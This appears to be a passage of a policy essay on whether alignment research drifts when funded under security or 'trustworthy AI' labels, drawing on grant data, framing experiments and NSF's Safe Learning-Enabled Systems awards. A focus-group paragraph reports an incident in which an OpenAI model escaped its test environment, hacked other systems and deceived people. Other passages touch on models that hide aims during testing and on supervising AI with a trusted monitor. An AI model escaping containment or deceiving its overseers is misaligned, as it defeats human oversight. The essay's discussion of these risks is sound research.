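Watching scientists at work avoids some of these problems. In *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'*, Möllers studied a German university team as it developed a "smart" video surveillance system with government money. The team had to satisfy the government's commission, its own research interests and its members' career needs, which often conflicted. An observer can record how a team tailors a problem to these demands before its members forget that they ever saw it differently. But such a study takes a long time and covers only one team.

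Gläser and Laudel recommend checking interviews against each scientist's publications. If a researcher says that she never stopped studying deception, her papers will show when she last published on it. Interviewers still have to ask her about any ideas she set aside without publishing.

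## What grant and publication data show

Scientists can't report changes in their work that they never noticed, but those changes may be visible in their publications. Economists have compared the grants and papers of thousands of scientists, including people who lost a grant competition or never entered it. But most of their measures rely on titles and abstracts, which scientists can change without changing the research.

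### The price of a new topic

NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for topics the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the Harvard economist Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. He used software to score how similar the text of each call was to scientists' earlier publications. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on that similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals.

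The data contained about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, and scientists applied in roughly one in 1,800 of them. The causal interpretation depends on comparing how the same scientist responded to calls that were closer to or further from her work and that offered more or less money. The model has to include competitors because large sums attract them and they deter other scientists from applying. Leaving them out would make scientists seem to care less about money than they do.

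Myers found that getting a scientist to shift research topic by one standard deviation of similarity took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of *The Elasticity of Science* put this at an extra $1 million a year. The shift in topic is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

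In one comparison, first-year NIH awards under targeted calls were about 9% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area. The calls mainly attracted scientists who were already working on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

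The way NIH chooses the topics weakens the estimate. Staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which tend to be subjects scientists find less appealing. Some of the reluctance counted as an effect of distance may therefore be dislike of the subject.

If researchers need much more money to change topic, relabelling is more likely than goal drift in the short run. Suppose our alignment researcher can expect $100,000 a year from an ordinary fund, after allowing for the chance of rejection. If Myers's figure applied to her, she would want an expected $400,000 before switching to a slightly different topic. A security agency offering $150,000 would not persuade her to switch, but she would have good reason to rewrite her abstract, which might take an afternoon. If the reviewers won't accept the new description, she will probably not apply, and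 the agency will fund someone who was already studying what it wants.

The argument is weaker over a longer period. She has to learn a new topic only once, while a better fit with the funder may help her at every renewal. Her students have less past work to abandon than she does. Changing topic may also be cheaper in AI than in biomedicine, where a single piece of lab equipment often costs over $100,000. A researcher who tests language models could use the same computers and much of the same software to study deception or missing data.

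### What happens after the call

Funders want scientists to do the work as well as move to a new topic. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, which drew 1,234 applications and led to 152 grants. They measured how similar scientists' publications were to the text of each call, from five years before it to five years after. They compared applicants with Swedish scientists in the same fields who had similar earlier publication records but had not applied.

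Applicants moved about 12% of a standard deviation further towards the topic of the call than scientists who had not applied. Losing applicants moved about as far as winners. The estimated difference was under 2% of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives applicants ideas and collaborators, and that those who lose keep these and find the money elsewhere.

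If that is right, a government that publishes a call for alignment research could influence people it never pays. But the data also fit another explanation, which is that scientists who were already planning to move towards a topic had the most reason to apply. Nobody can match people on plans they haven't published. Some of the movement may also have been a change in vocabulary, because the software compares words. A scientist who had learned to write "cybersecurity" for one application might well use it in her next paper.

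Other studies suggest that when researchers change topics during a grant, the change often doesn't last. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some had grants with aims set by the funder, and the others had chosen their own aims. Those with funder-set aims changed their research interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended. Myers found that winners of NIH's targeted grants first published work close to the call, then moved away from it within about five years.

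A study by the Research on Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about Swiss and Norwegian grants, as Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* reported. The conference abstract *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* appears to describe the same project. It covers more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others, and includes Danish data.

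These results suggest that a security grant may not permanently change an alignment researcher's interests, but also that a government may not be able to create alignment researchers by paying computer scientists for three years. In the countries studied, scientists could return to ordinary grants afterwards, an option alignment researchers may not have. The studies also followed people who already had careers, so they would miss the slower change that Oreskes described in oceanography, where the Navy influenced which specialists the field trained.

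### Funding people instead of projects

If project grants keep scientists close to safe, predictable work, funders could instead choose scientists and let them decide what to study. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Gustavo Manso and Joshua Graff Zivin compared NIH's standard project grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit, according to MIT News. The institute gives its investigators long appointments, tolerates early failure and leaves them free to change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more clearly defined deliverables.

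Because Hughes investigators are exceptional scientists, the economists compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators, and compared how both groups' output changed over time. In 2011 they reported that the Hughes programme roughly doubled the number of papers that reached the most-cited 1%, and that the investigators explored new subjects more.

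The institute chooses people it expects to do well, and its judges may have seen promise that did not yet show in their publications. Its investigators also received prestige and security along with a long horizon, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. In a survey experiment by Myers and Tham, longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured professors, which suggests that security was important. Respondents also said that longer or larger grants would make them less concerned with speed.

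The investigators, who had the most freedom, changed topics more than the other scientists. Measuring drift by topic changes alone therefore can't show whether the changes were good. An auditor would also need to find out why the scientists changed topics.

### Patents for other diseases

Research funded under one heading can also be useful under another. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues measured how often this happens at NIH, where most institutes focus on particular diseases or parts of the body. They linked grants to the publications those grants supported, and the publications to company patents that cited them or closely related papers.

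The economists compared areas by their luck near the funding cut-off, because NIH may give more money to areas that were about to produce inventions anyway, which would skew a simple comparison of well-funded and poorly funded areas. Committees score applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. If an area has ten applications just above or below the cut-off, one would expect about five to succeed. If seven do, the area has received a small windfall that has little to do with its promise. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the next, which supports treating it as chance.

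An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the patents by disease, they estimated 1.4 more for the disease the funding institute was responsible for and 2.2 more for other diseases. (They estimated each number separately, so the two don't add up to 2.7.) One reason for the patents on other diseases is that much of the research concerns basic processes. The National Cancer Institute might fund a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and a company might use it to develop a treatment for damaged tissue.

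The total is more reliable than the split between the same disease and others. Both halves have wide margins of error, and a second method, which did not use the windfalls, gave 2.7 patents for the same disease and 2.3 for others. The evidence supports the conclusion that a large part of the benefit crossed between diseases, but not that most of it did. Patents were also matched to diseases only approximately, based on which institute had funded most of the papers a patent cited.

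This is some of the best evidence for Baum's argument about co-benefits, and NIH's structure helps explain it. The institutes pay for research on their own diseases, but committees organised by scientific subject judge its quality, often for several institutes at once. A cell biologist seeking cancer funding therefore has to convince other cell biologists. A government could copy this by having a security agency fund alignment research and alignment researchers score the proposals.

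But research that benefits other diseases in general may not help a particular one. Cancer research may have done nothing for some rare disease, just as research on secure software may help many areas of computing without showing whether an AI system would deceive its overseers. Patents are also more likely to come from research that companies can sell. Alignment research might mainly produce warnings or negative results, which nobody would patent.

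### When lobbyists name the disease

Patient groups have tried the opposite of near-term framing by asking Congress for research on their own disease by name. Hegde and Sampat, in *Can private money buy public science?*, studied whether this works, using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. They measured research funding by searching grants for disease names and compared the results with NIH's own figures for 33 of the diseases.

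NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that lobbying leads members of Congress to add "soft earmarks" to the reports that accompany spending bills. These passages urge NIH to study a disease but do not set aside money for it. NIH then responds mostly through targeted calls, and much less through grants for projects that scientists propose themselves. Hegde explained in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) that the agency has to pay attention to what the legislators who fund it want.

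The estimated effect of lobbying was between 3% and 15% of new spending on rare diseases. These diseases accounted for less than a third of NIH's grants, so lobbying probably influenced no more than about a twentieth of the total. Lobbying worked best when deaths were rising or the science had recently advanced. This makes the estimate harder to interpret, because patient groups have more reason to lobby at those times and NIH might have increased funding anyway. Lobbying's influence is more believable because it worked through earmarks and targeted calls, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

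NIH could also widen a request before it reached scientists. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus. Myers found that the call that included a Zika vaccine, "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", also covered many other viruses and resistant bacteria. NIH may have had good scientific reasons for this. Even so, an advocate who persuades Congress to mention loss of control should check the resulting solicitation, since officials could broaden the request to cover AI risks of every kind.

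### Removing words from American grants

In 2025 the US government came close to running an experiment in rewording grant documents. In March, after President Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, NIH told its staff to review awards before releasing the next year's money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its documents contained DEI language, staff were to ask for a new version without it. A court struck down the directives in June.

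Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of 37,790 continuing NIH awards in 2024 and 2025. Because they followed the same projects, differences could not come from NIH choosing different ones. They checked the summaries against a list of 235 terms that NIH reportedly began using to screen applications in December 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries with at least one of the terms in 2024, 39.7% had none a year later. Over the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 such summaries had lost all their terms.

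Scientists had earlier added the same kind of vocabulary. The share of new NIH awards containing a listed term rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and by a similar amount among the same lead researchers. Another study that Xie and colleagues cite found that such terms began to disappear from NIH abstracts in late 2024, before anyone had issued an instruction to remove them. In both cases, researchers seem to have anticipated what a funder wanted, as the German applicants in Serrano Velarde's study apparently did.

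The edits also changed the government's record of what it was funding. NIH uses software to sort awards into more than 300 categories by their text, and reports the spending in each to Congress. Xie and colleagues identified projects that had been studying a racial or ethnic minority, using records such as who had enrolled in their clinical trials. They then checked which of these projects stayed in the category for minority health research:

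| Project summary in 2025 | Share that stayed in the category |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% |
| Revised, but still named the population | 92.1% |
| No longer named the population | 15.0% |

The projects kept their funding. The official totals showed a fall in minority health research that may not have happened. A count based on text can therefore suggest dilution when projects have only been relabelled.

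It is much harder to establish whether the research also changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose new summaries no longer named the population. In 49, aims that had concerned the population were recast. A team might have described the same trial more vaguely, or it might have stopped looking for differences between groups of patients. Most of the trial and publication records dated from before the edits, so they could show what a project had been doing but not what it did next. Some trials were still listed as active, which is modest evidence that work on the population continued.

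The study has other limits. Nobody outside NIH and the universities knows who made each edit. Two of the three reviewers were also authors, and all three knew the study's aim, although they could not see which projects had lost the category. Unlike in ordinary near-term framing, the scientists already had their grants and the funder demanded the changes. A new applicant has more freedom to redesign the project itself.

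Rewording gave less protection when officials seemed to object to the subject itself. Awards that named sexual and gender minorities were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be terminated, even after Xie and colleagues controlled for the number of listed terms, the institute and the type of grant. NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals was also cancelled in 1993 despite its neutral name. Replacing "loss of control" with "reliability" in an alignment proposal can satisfy an official who dislikes the phrase, but it probably won't save the grant if the official dislikes research that might give reasons to delay AI.

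### Safety scores that follow capability

Funders of AI research could avoid some of these problems, but not all, by looking at results instead of descriptions. Many researchers report results as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and a benchmark with "safety" in its description can mostly measure something else.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability across dozens of language models. They combined each model's scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with the model's score on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was about 0.8 for a benchmark of moral judgement and another of truthfulness, but much weaker for some tests of bias. More capable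 models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer.

The paper's title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. A company could raise its score on the truthfulness benchmark simply by training a larger model, as it already planned to do. If a government paid for improvements in that score, much of its safety budget could go to ordinary AI development, even if every application were honest.

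A property can be important even when the correlation is high. People need AI systems to be truthful, and it is good news if more capable systems make fewer mistakes. The correlation also describes differences between the models available in 2024, so it may not hold for later models or for every method of improving a score. But a high correlation does weaken the case for spending scarce alignment money on that property, because companies have their own reasons to improve it.

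A funder could instead ask whether a method improves safety scores among models of equal capability. That would test our researcher's work better. But to judge work on deception, her funder would still need models with deliberately planted aims, because a model may behave well only during tests.

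## Experiments on how framing changes support

The argument for near-term framing assumes that funders would give less, or nothing, to catastrophic-risk AI research described as such. This is hard to test with grant records, because nobody sees how the same proposal would have done in different words. Experimenters can instead give randomly assigned groups different messages and compare their responses. Most of their subjects have been members of the public, who don't award grants but do elect the politicians who set budgets.

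### Headlines about extinction

A researcher who says her work addresses both extinction risk and present harms might weaken her own case if warnings about extinction made people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

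The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

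This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract individual readers, so our alignment researcher can probably mention future deception and present reliability together. It doesn't settle AlgorithmWatch's worry about crowding out, which is about money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

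### Emails to state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University ran one of the few experiments on officials. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions of a message. The control versions described the think tank, while the others offered either expert information or a story. Each version also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about competition between the United States and China and one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

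*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* measured engagement by clicks on links and by webinar registration or attendance. It reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control emails. These are relative increases, so if 3% of offices had responded to a control email, about 4% would have responded to a story.

In an email experiment, legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic messages about AI, regardless of party. This is evidence against the common assumption that politicians pay attention to AI mainly when somebody mentions competitiveness. But neither message was about catastrophe, and the emails went out about a year before ChatGPT was released.

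Clicks show interest rather than agreement, since a legislator might open a fact sheet on AI to prepare an argument against it. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

### Jobs, weapons and existential risk

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared catastrophic, security and present-harm messages more directly. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

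Respondents had to rank the messages, so some theme had to come last. There was no comparison group that saw no message, so we can't tell how much the existential messages persuaded people, if at all. With only three messages in a theme, one unpopular sentence was enough to pull down the result for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public through everyday concerns, so the result fit their aim.

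The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. It concerns mass death as well as security, so people weren't rejecting every kind of catastrophe.

The success of the jobs messages is less useful to alignment researchers than it looks. A voter who contacts her representative about jobs presumably wants the government to protect jobs. The government could do that without funding any research on whether AI systems deceive their overseers.

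*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they heard it. The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks. In the first round, it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

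For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then stopped treating catastrophe as implausible, and many were horrified. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and reported no effect sizes, so the approach is promising but still needs a proper test. In the first round, participants had supported six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is the kind of agreement for different reasons that Stix and Maas describe, although participants agreed on regulation and were not asked about research funding.

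Competitiveness, another standard near-term argument, seems to appeal less to American voters than safety does. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 American voters in February 2026 and found that they chose rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI as a result. It might therefore help an applicant to mention competitiveness to an agency that has to promote it, but a minister defending the same programme to voters might do better to talk about safety.

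What the long-term aim is called also matters. According to a summary of *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the research group Rethink Priorities found that people liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" relatively well and consistently preferred it to "longtermism". This fits Baum's doubt that the far future moves many people, and suggests that researchers can name the catastrophe without mentioning distant generations.

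### When a risk feels close

Near-term language appeals partly because it makes a risk feel close to people's own lives. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested whether that feeling leads to support for a policy. Participants used the researchers' AI tool to write a story about themselves. In the story for one experiment, they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the story for the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their daily lives. One comparison group read an expert's story on a related subject, and another used the tool to write about something unrelated.

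| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

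The two risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support rose substantially only for satellite security. This difference doesn't show that security arguments work better than scientific ones, because the experiments measured support differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues used two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, and chose the later questions to leave more room for scores to rise. The experiments also concerned different policies, whereas near-term framing gives different reasons for the same policy. They do show that people can come to feel a risk as their own without becoming much more willing to pay for the research.

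### The climate parallel

Climate campaigners have been trying to reframe their subject for much longer. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet's hope that reframing could "generate the level of public engagement required for policy action". Some early experiments were encouraging. In a 2012 paper mentioned by Climate Home News, emphasizing public health made people feel hopeful in a way consistent with support for climate policies. Other experiments have found that arguments about national or economic security can affect support for clean energy.

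*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with about 1,670 Americans in total. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, community life or health, then answered questions about government policy, their own behaviour and their willingness to take part as citizens. The average effects of the different texts on these answers were very small, and none was statistically significant.

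Earlier work by Bain and colleagues suggested that new frames might work best on people who doubt climate change. Bernauer and McGrath used very similar wording for several of their texts and found no such gain. Some of their estimates for people who didn't think climate change was serious were negative, but not statistically significant.

An experiment with a few hundred readers per text can easily miss an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and Bernauer and McGrath acknowledge that they may have missed a real effect. They still advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because time, money and public attention are limited and promoting other benefits could crowd out that message. Alignment researchers face the same trade-off if they all describe their work as security and nobody makes the case about loss of control.

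### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because experimenters measured different responses, such as feeling hopeful, clicking on a link, ranking a message first or supporting a tax. A message can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Bernauer and McGrath also suspect that many experiments that find no effect are never published, which would make framing look more powerful than it is.

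They give several other reasons why a simple change of wording may do little:

- Competing messages. In ordinary life, people hear opponents as well as advocates. An experiment with a single message measures how persuasive it is when nobody replies.
- Prior beliefs. People tend to choose information that fits what they already think. Ideology, income and social norms also influence their views on climate policy, and a paragraph of text can't change those.
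- Earlier exposure. Participants may have heard an argument many times before the experiment begins. If it persuaded them years ago, hearing it again will have little effect, and the experimenter will underestimate it.

If researchers show people a framing only once and question them right after they read it, they can't tell whether any effect will last a week or whether a year of repetition would make it larger.

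Framing effects seem larger among people who know less about the subject. In the science funding experiment, support among people unfamiliar with the subject was 0.32 standard deviations higher with the personal story than with the expert's story, while the difference among other people was almost zero. Schiff and Schiff got more engagement from legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Framing should therefore matter most where AI catastrophe is still a new idea.

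### How familiar the idea is in 2026

For several years, voters have been willing to say they are concerned about AI catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey in which 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 69% of Americans thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17% mostly beneficial. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents give up nothing by supporting an off switch, and "mostly harmful" could mean unemployment as easily as extinction, but probably few of them found the idea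 of dangerous AI strange.

However, they gave it a low priority. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose data, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. People were also less familiar with the evidence than with the idea. Participants in the Engagious focus groups readily brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but most had never heard of the Hugging Face incident.

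By late 2026, voters may understand catastrophic risk even when a politician describes it directly. She still has to convince them that it could really happen and that it deserves money ahead of other things. An account of a real incident might do that without changing the subject to jobs.

Catastrophic risk may need even less reframing for security officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts, including former senior officials and retired military officers, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute reported that most thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and experts who already cared about the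 subject may have been more willing to answer its 70 questions.

### From a survey answer to a grant

None of these experiments measured funding, and none followed a research project to see whether it kept its original aim. A survey respondent reads one message and gives an opinion that commits her to nothing, whereas a programme officer has to choose between proposals and defend the choice to her agency. Legislators, ministers and the officials who write solicitations come between the public and the programme officer, and any of them may want something else.

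Framing could matter less in a grant decision than in a survey, because expert reviewers know the subject and are harder to sway with a new description. It could also matter more, because a solicitation may exclude a proposal for addressing the wrong problem, and describing the proposal differently may be enough to make it eligible.

A funder could measure how much framing affects reviewers' support by giving matched panels the same alignment proposals, changing only the stated purpose (preventing loss of control, improving security, or both), and comparing their scores. To learn whether the framing also changed the research, the funder would have to pay for some of the projects under each description and read what the researchers published several years later.

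## United States: alignment research under "trustworthy" and "safe" AI

American grant records provide a cruder test than that experiment would. NSF has funded research on "trustworthy" and "safe" AI for years and publishes a summary of each project, so anyone can count how many summaries describe a problem that alignment researchers would consider part of their field.

### Trustworthy AI grants before ChatGPT

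The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives one such count, for grants from NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Analysts at the Federation, a policy organisation in Washington, searched the directorate's awards for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen grants from each year, discarded those that weren't about AI, and assigned each of the others a main research direction. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI. The remaining grants were for making AI more capable or applying it to other subjects.

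| Main direction | Approximate share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions) | 6% |
| Interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs) | 2% |
| Fairness | 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four | 10–15%, with no clear trend |

Including projects that had trustworthy AI as a second or third aim raised the total to about 18%.

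The analysts asked readers to treat these estimates cautiously, and the samples were small. In a sample of 100, a 2% share is about two grants of average size. If 12 of 100 AI grants fell under trustworthy AI, the true share could easily be anywhere from 7% to 20%. Each year's sample contained fewer than 100 AI grants, so the uncertainty was larger than that, and the analysis could have missed a moderate rise in funding.

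Robustness and interpretability, at about 8% together, are the directions closest to catastrophic-risk AI research. But the Federation of American Scientists illustrates them with one project to stop an image-recognition model from relying on coincidences in its training data, and another to find out which features of a résumé raise its score in a hiring program. Methods from either project might someday help someone examine a dangerous system, though neither project has that purpose. The analysts had no category for alignment, and its share was probably well below 8% unless much of it was classified under other headings.

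The last fiscal year these figures cover ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They still suggest that promoting a term in official plans has a limited effect on grants. National AI research plans made trustworthiness an objective in 2016 and again in 2019, yet the analysts saw no clear increase in its share. NSF put around $20 million a year into programmes specifically for trustworthy AI, out of nearly $800 million for AI research.

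### A philanthropy pays into a public programme

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which NSF announced in February 2023, is a more direct test of near-term framing because one funder's original aim is on record and can be compared with the solicitation and the winning projects. NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and classified the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

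Much of the solicitation covered problems familiar to alignment researchers. One failure NSF wanted to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what DARPA calls goal misgeneralisation. NSF also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that outside tests would miss. It excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, a sensible precaution against what Ren and colleagues later called safetywashing.

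The central requirement was that a system's "end-to-end safety guarantees must be specified clearly and precisely". Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and provide a way to check it. The larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual system.

Control engineers, who design the software that steers machines, already had a way of doing this. Let x(t) be the state of a car at time t, including its position and speed. Let S be the set of safe states, for example those in which the car can still stop before hitting the one in front. The engineer tries to prove that

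if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S at every later time t

as long as the brakes, sensors and road surface behave as assumed. Engineers call this property forward invariance.

Nobody knows how to write down S for an honest language model. NSF also allowed empirical standards, so our alignment researcher could have proposed one, such as finding 90% of the hidden aims planted in a set of models. But NSF also wanted guarantees based on data from realistic operating conditions, and if a model can distinguish a test from real use, producing those conditions is the hardest part of her research. She was eligible to apply, but a control engineer could have met the requirements much more easily.

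Open Philanthropy could not correct for this during project selection, because NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy could observe the process and read anonymous reviews, but its employees could not take part in any proposal. These rules protected the public programme from a private donor's preferences. They also meant that the chosen projects would reflect the donor's aim only to the extent that the solicitation expressed it and the reviewers applied it.

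### The first 11 projects

NSF announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023. The table below classifies the projects using NSF's titles and summaries, and the universities' descriptions where these are more detailed. "General" projects concern AI that generates text or other content, since the most capable general-purpose systems do this. "Physical" projects concern robots, vehicles or equipment such as a power grid. Projects are "unclear" if neither appears in the descriptions.

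| First-named university | Subject | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Mathematical assurances for generative AI such as ChatGPT | General |
| UCLA | Safety constraints on AI that generates its output step by step | General |
| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors self-driving cars and home robots | Physical |
| Virginia Tech | Power systems under rare or unexpected events | Physical |
| Pennsylvania | Safe learning, tested on a kitchen robot | Physical |
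| Illinois | Adapting to unexpected changes in self-driving cars and aircraft | Physical |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Physical |
| Nebraska–Lincoln | Safety assessment of autonomous vehicles | Physical |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | Unclear |
| Michigan | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Unclear |
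| Pennsylvania, second project | Balancing safety against learning in unknown environments | Unclear |

Two of the 11 projects (18%) were clearly about general systems, six were about physical ones, and three were unclear. At least one of the unclear projects is probably about robotics, because its leaders are members of GRASP, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Counting all three as general would therefore overstate the share, at 45%.

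NSF's announcement doesn't list individual award amounts, but the solicitation capped each award at $1.5 million. The Harvard and UCLA projects therefore received at most $3 million combined, or about 28% of the first round's funding.

Even these two projects are not purely alignment research. The Harvard team wanted assurance that AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior" in the near and long term, which is a fair description of alignment. The UCLA team also hoped to align systems with human values, but its summary gives equal prominence to preventing bias and unexpected failures.

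It is unclear whether the partnership produced more research on general systems than the philanthropy, which was worried about advanced AI, could have funded by spending its $5 million on that research directly. The joint programme would supply more only if over a quarter of its $20 million went to general systems. At 18%, they would get about $3.6 million, and at 45% about $9.1 million. This comparison assumes that the second round had the same mix as the first, that awards were of similar size, and that none of NSF's own money would have gone to such research anyway.

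Direct grants gave the philanthropy much more control over the subject of the research. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records a $1 million grant in January 2024, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant was to study how far language models have developed internal models of their users and of themselves as distinct agents. It was about the size of the average award in NSF's first round, but its subject was much closer to the question of whether a model could deceive its overseers.

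### What a kitchen robot might teach

The sort shows what kind of system each team chose, but not what other researchers can learn from the work. According to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the researchers on the kitchen project planned to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. They would use visual examples to teach it what phrases such as "boil water" mean, so that it could check whether it was following the instruction. They would also make it monitor its own uncertainty, and look for situations in which it would fail.

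Alignment researchers need to do all of these things, including turning an instruction into something a machine can check without losing what the person meant. But a deceptive model might try to look competent to the experimenters, unlike a robot that spills water in a laboratory.

The Illinois project is related to alignment in a similar way. Its leaders wanted to extend Simplex, an arrangement in which a simpler, more dependable program takes control of a machine from a high-performance learning program when safety requires it. Some alignment researchers want to supervise a powerful AI with a weaker but more trusted one in much the same way. *Human–AI Safety* (2024), by two researchers who later attended a workshop for the programme, proposes connecting the safety methods of control engineering with generative AI. The proposal is plausible, but somebody has to define which states of a conversation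 are unsafe, and the trusted supervisor has to recognise them.

The sort also leaves out unsuccessful applicants. If no alignment researchers applied, the programme failed to attract them, perhaps because of the word "systems" or the demand for guarantees. If 50 applied and lost, the reviewers preferred other work. NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

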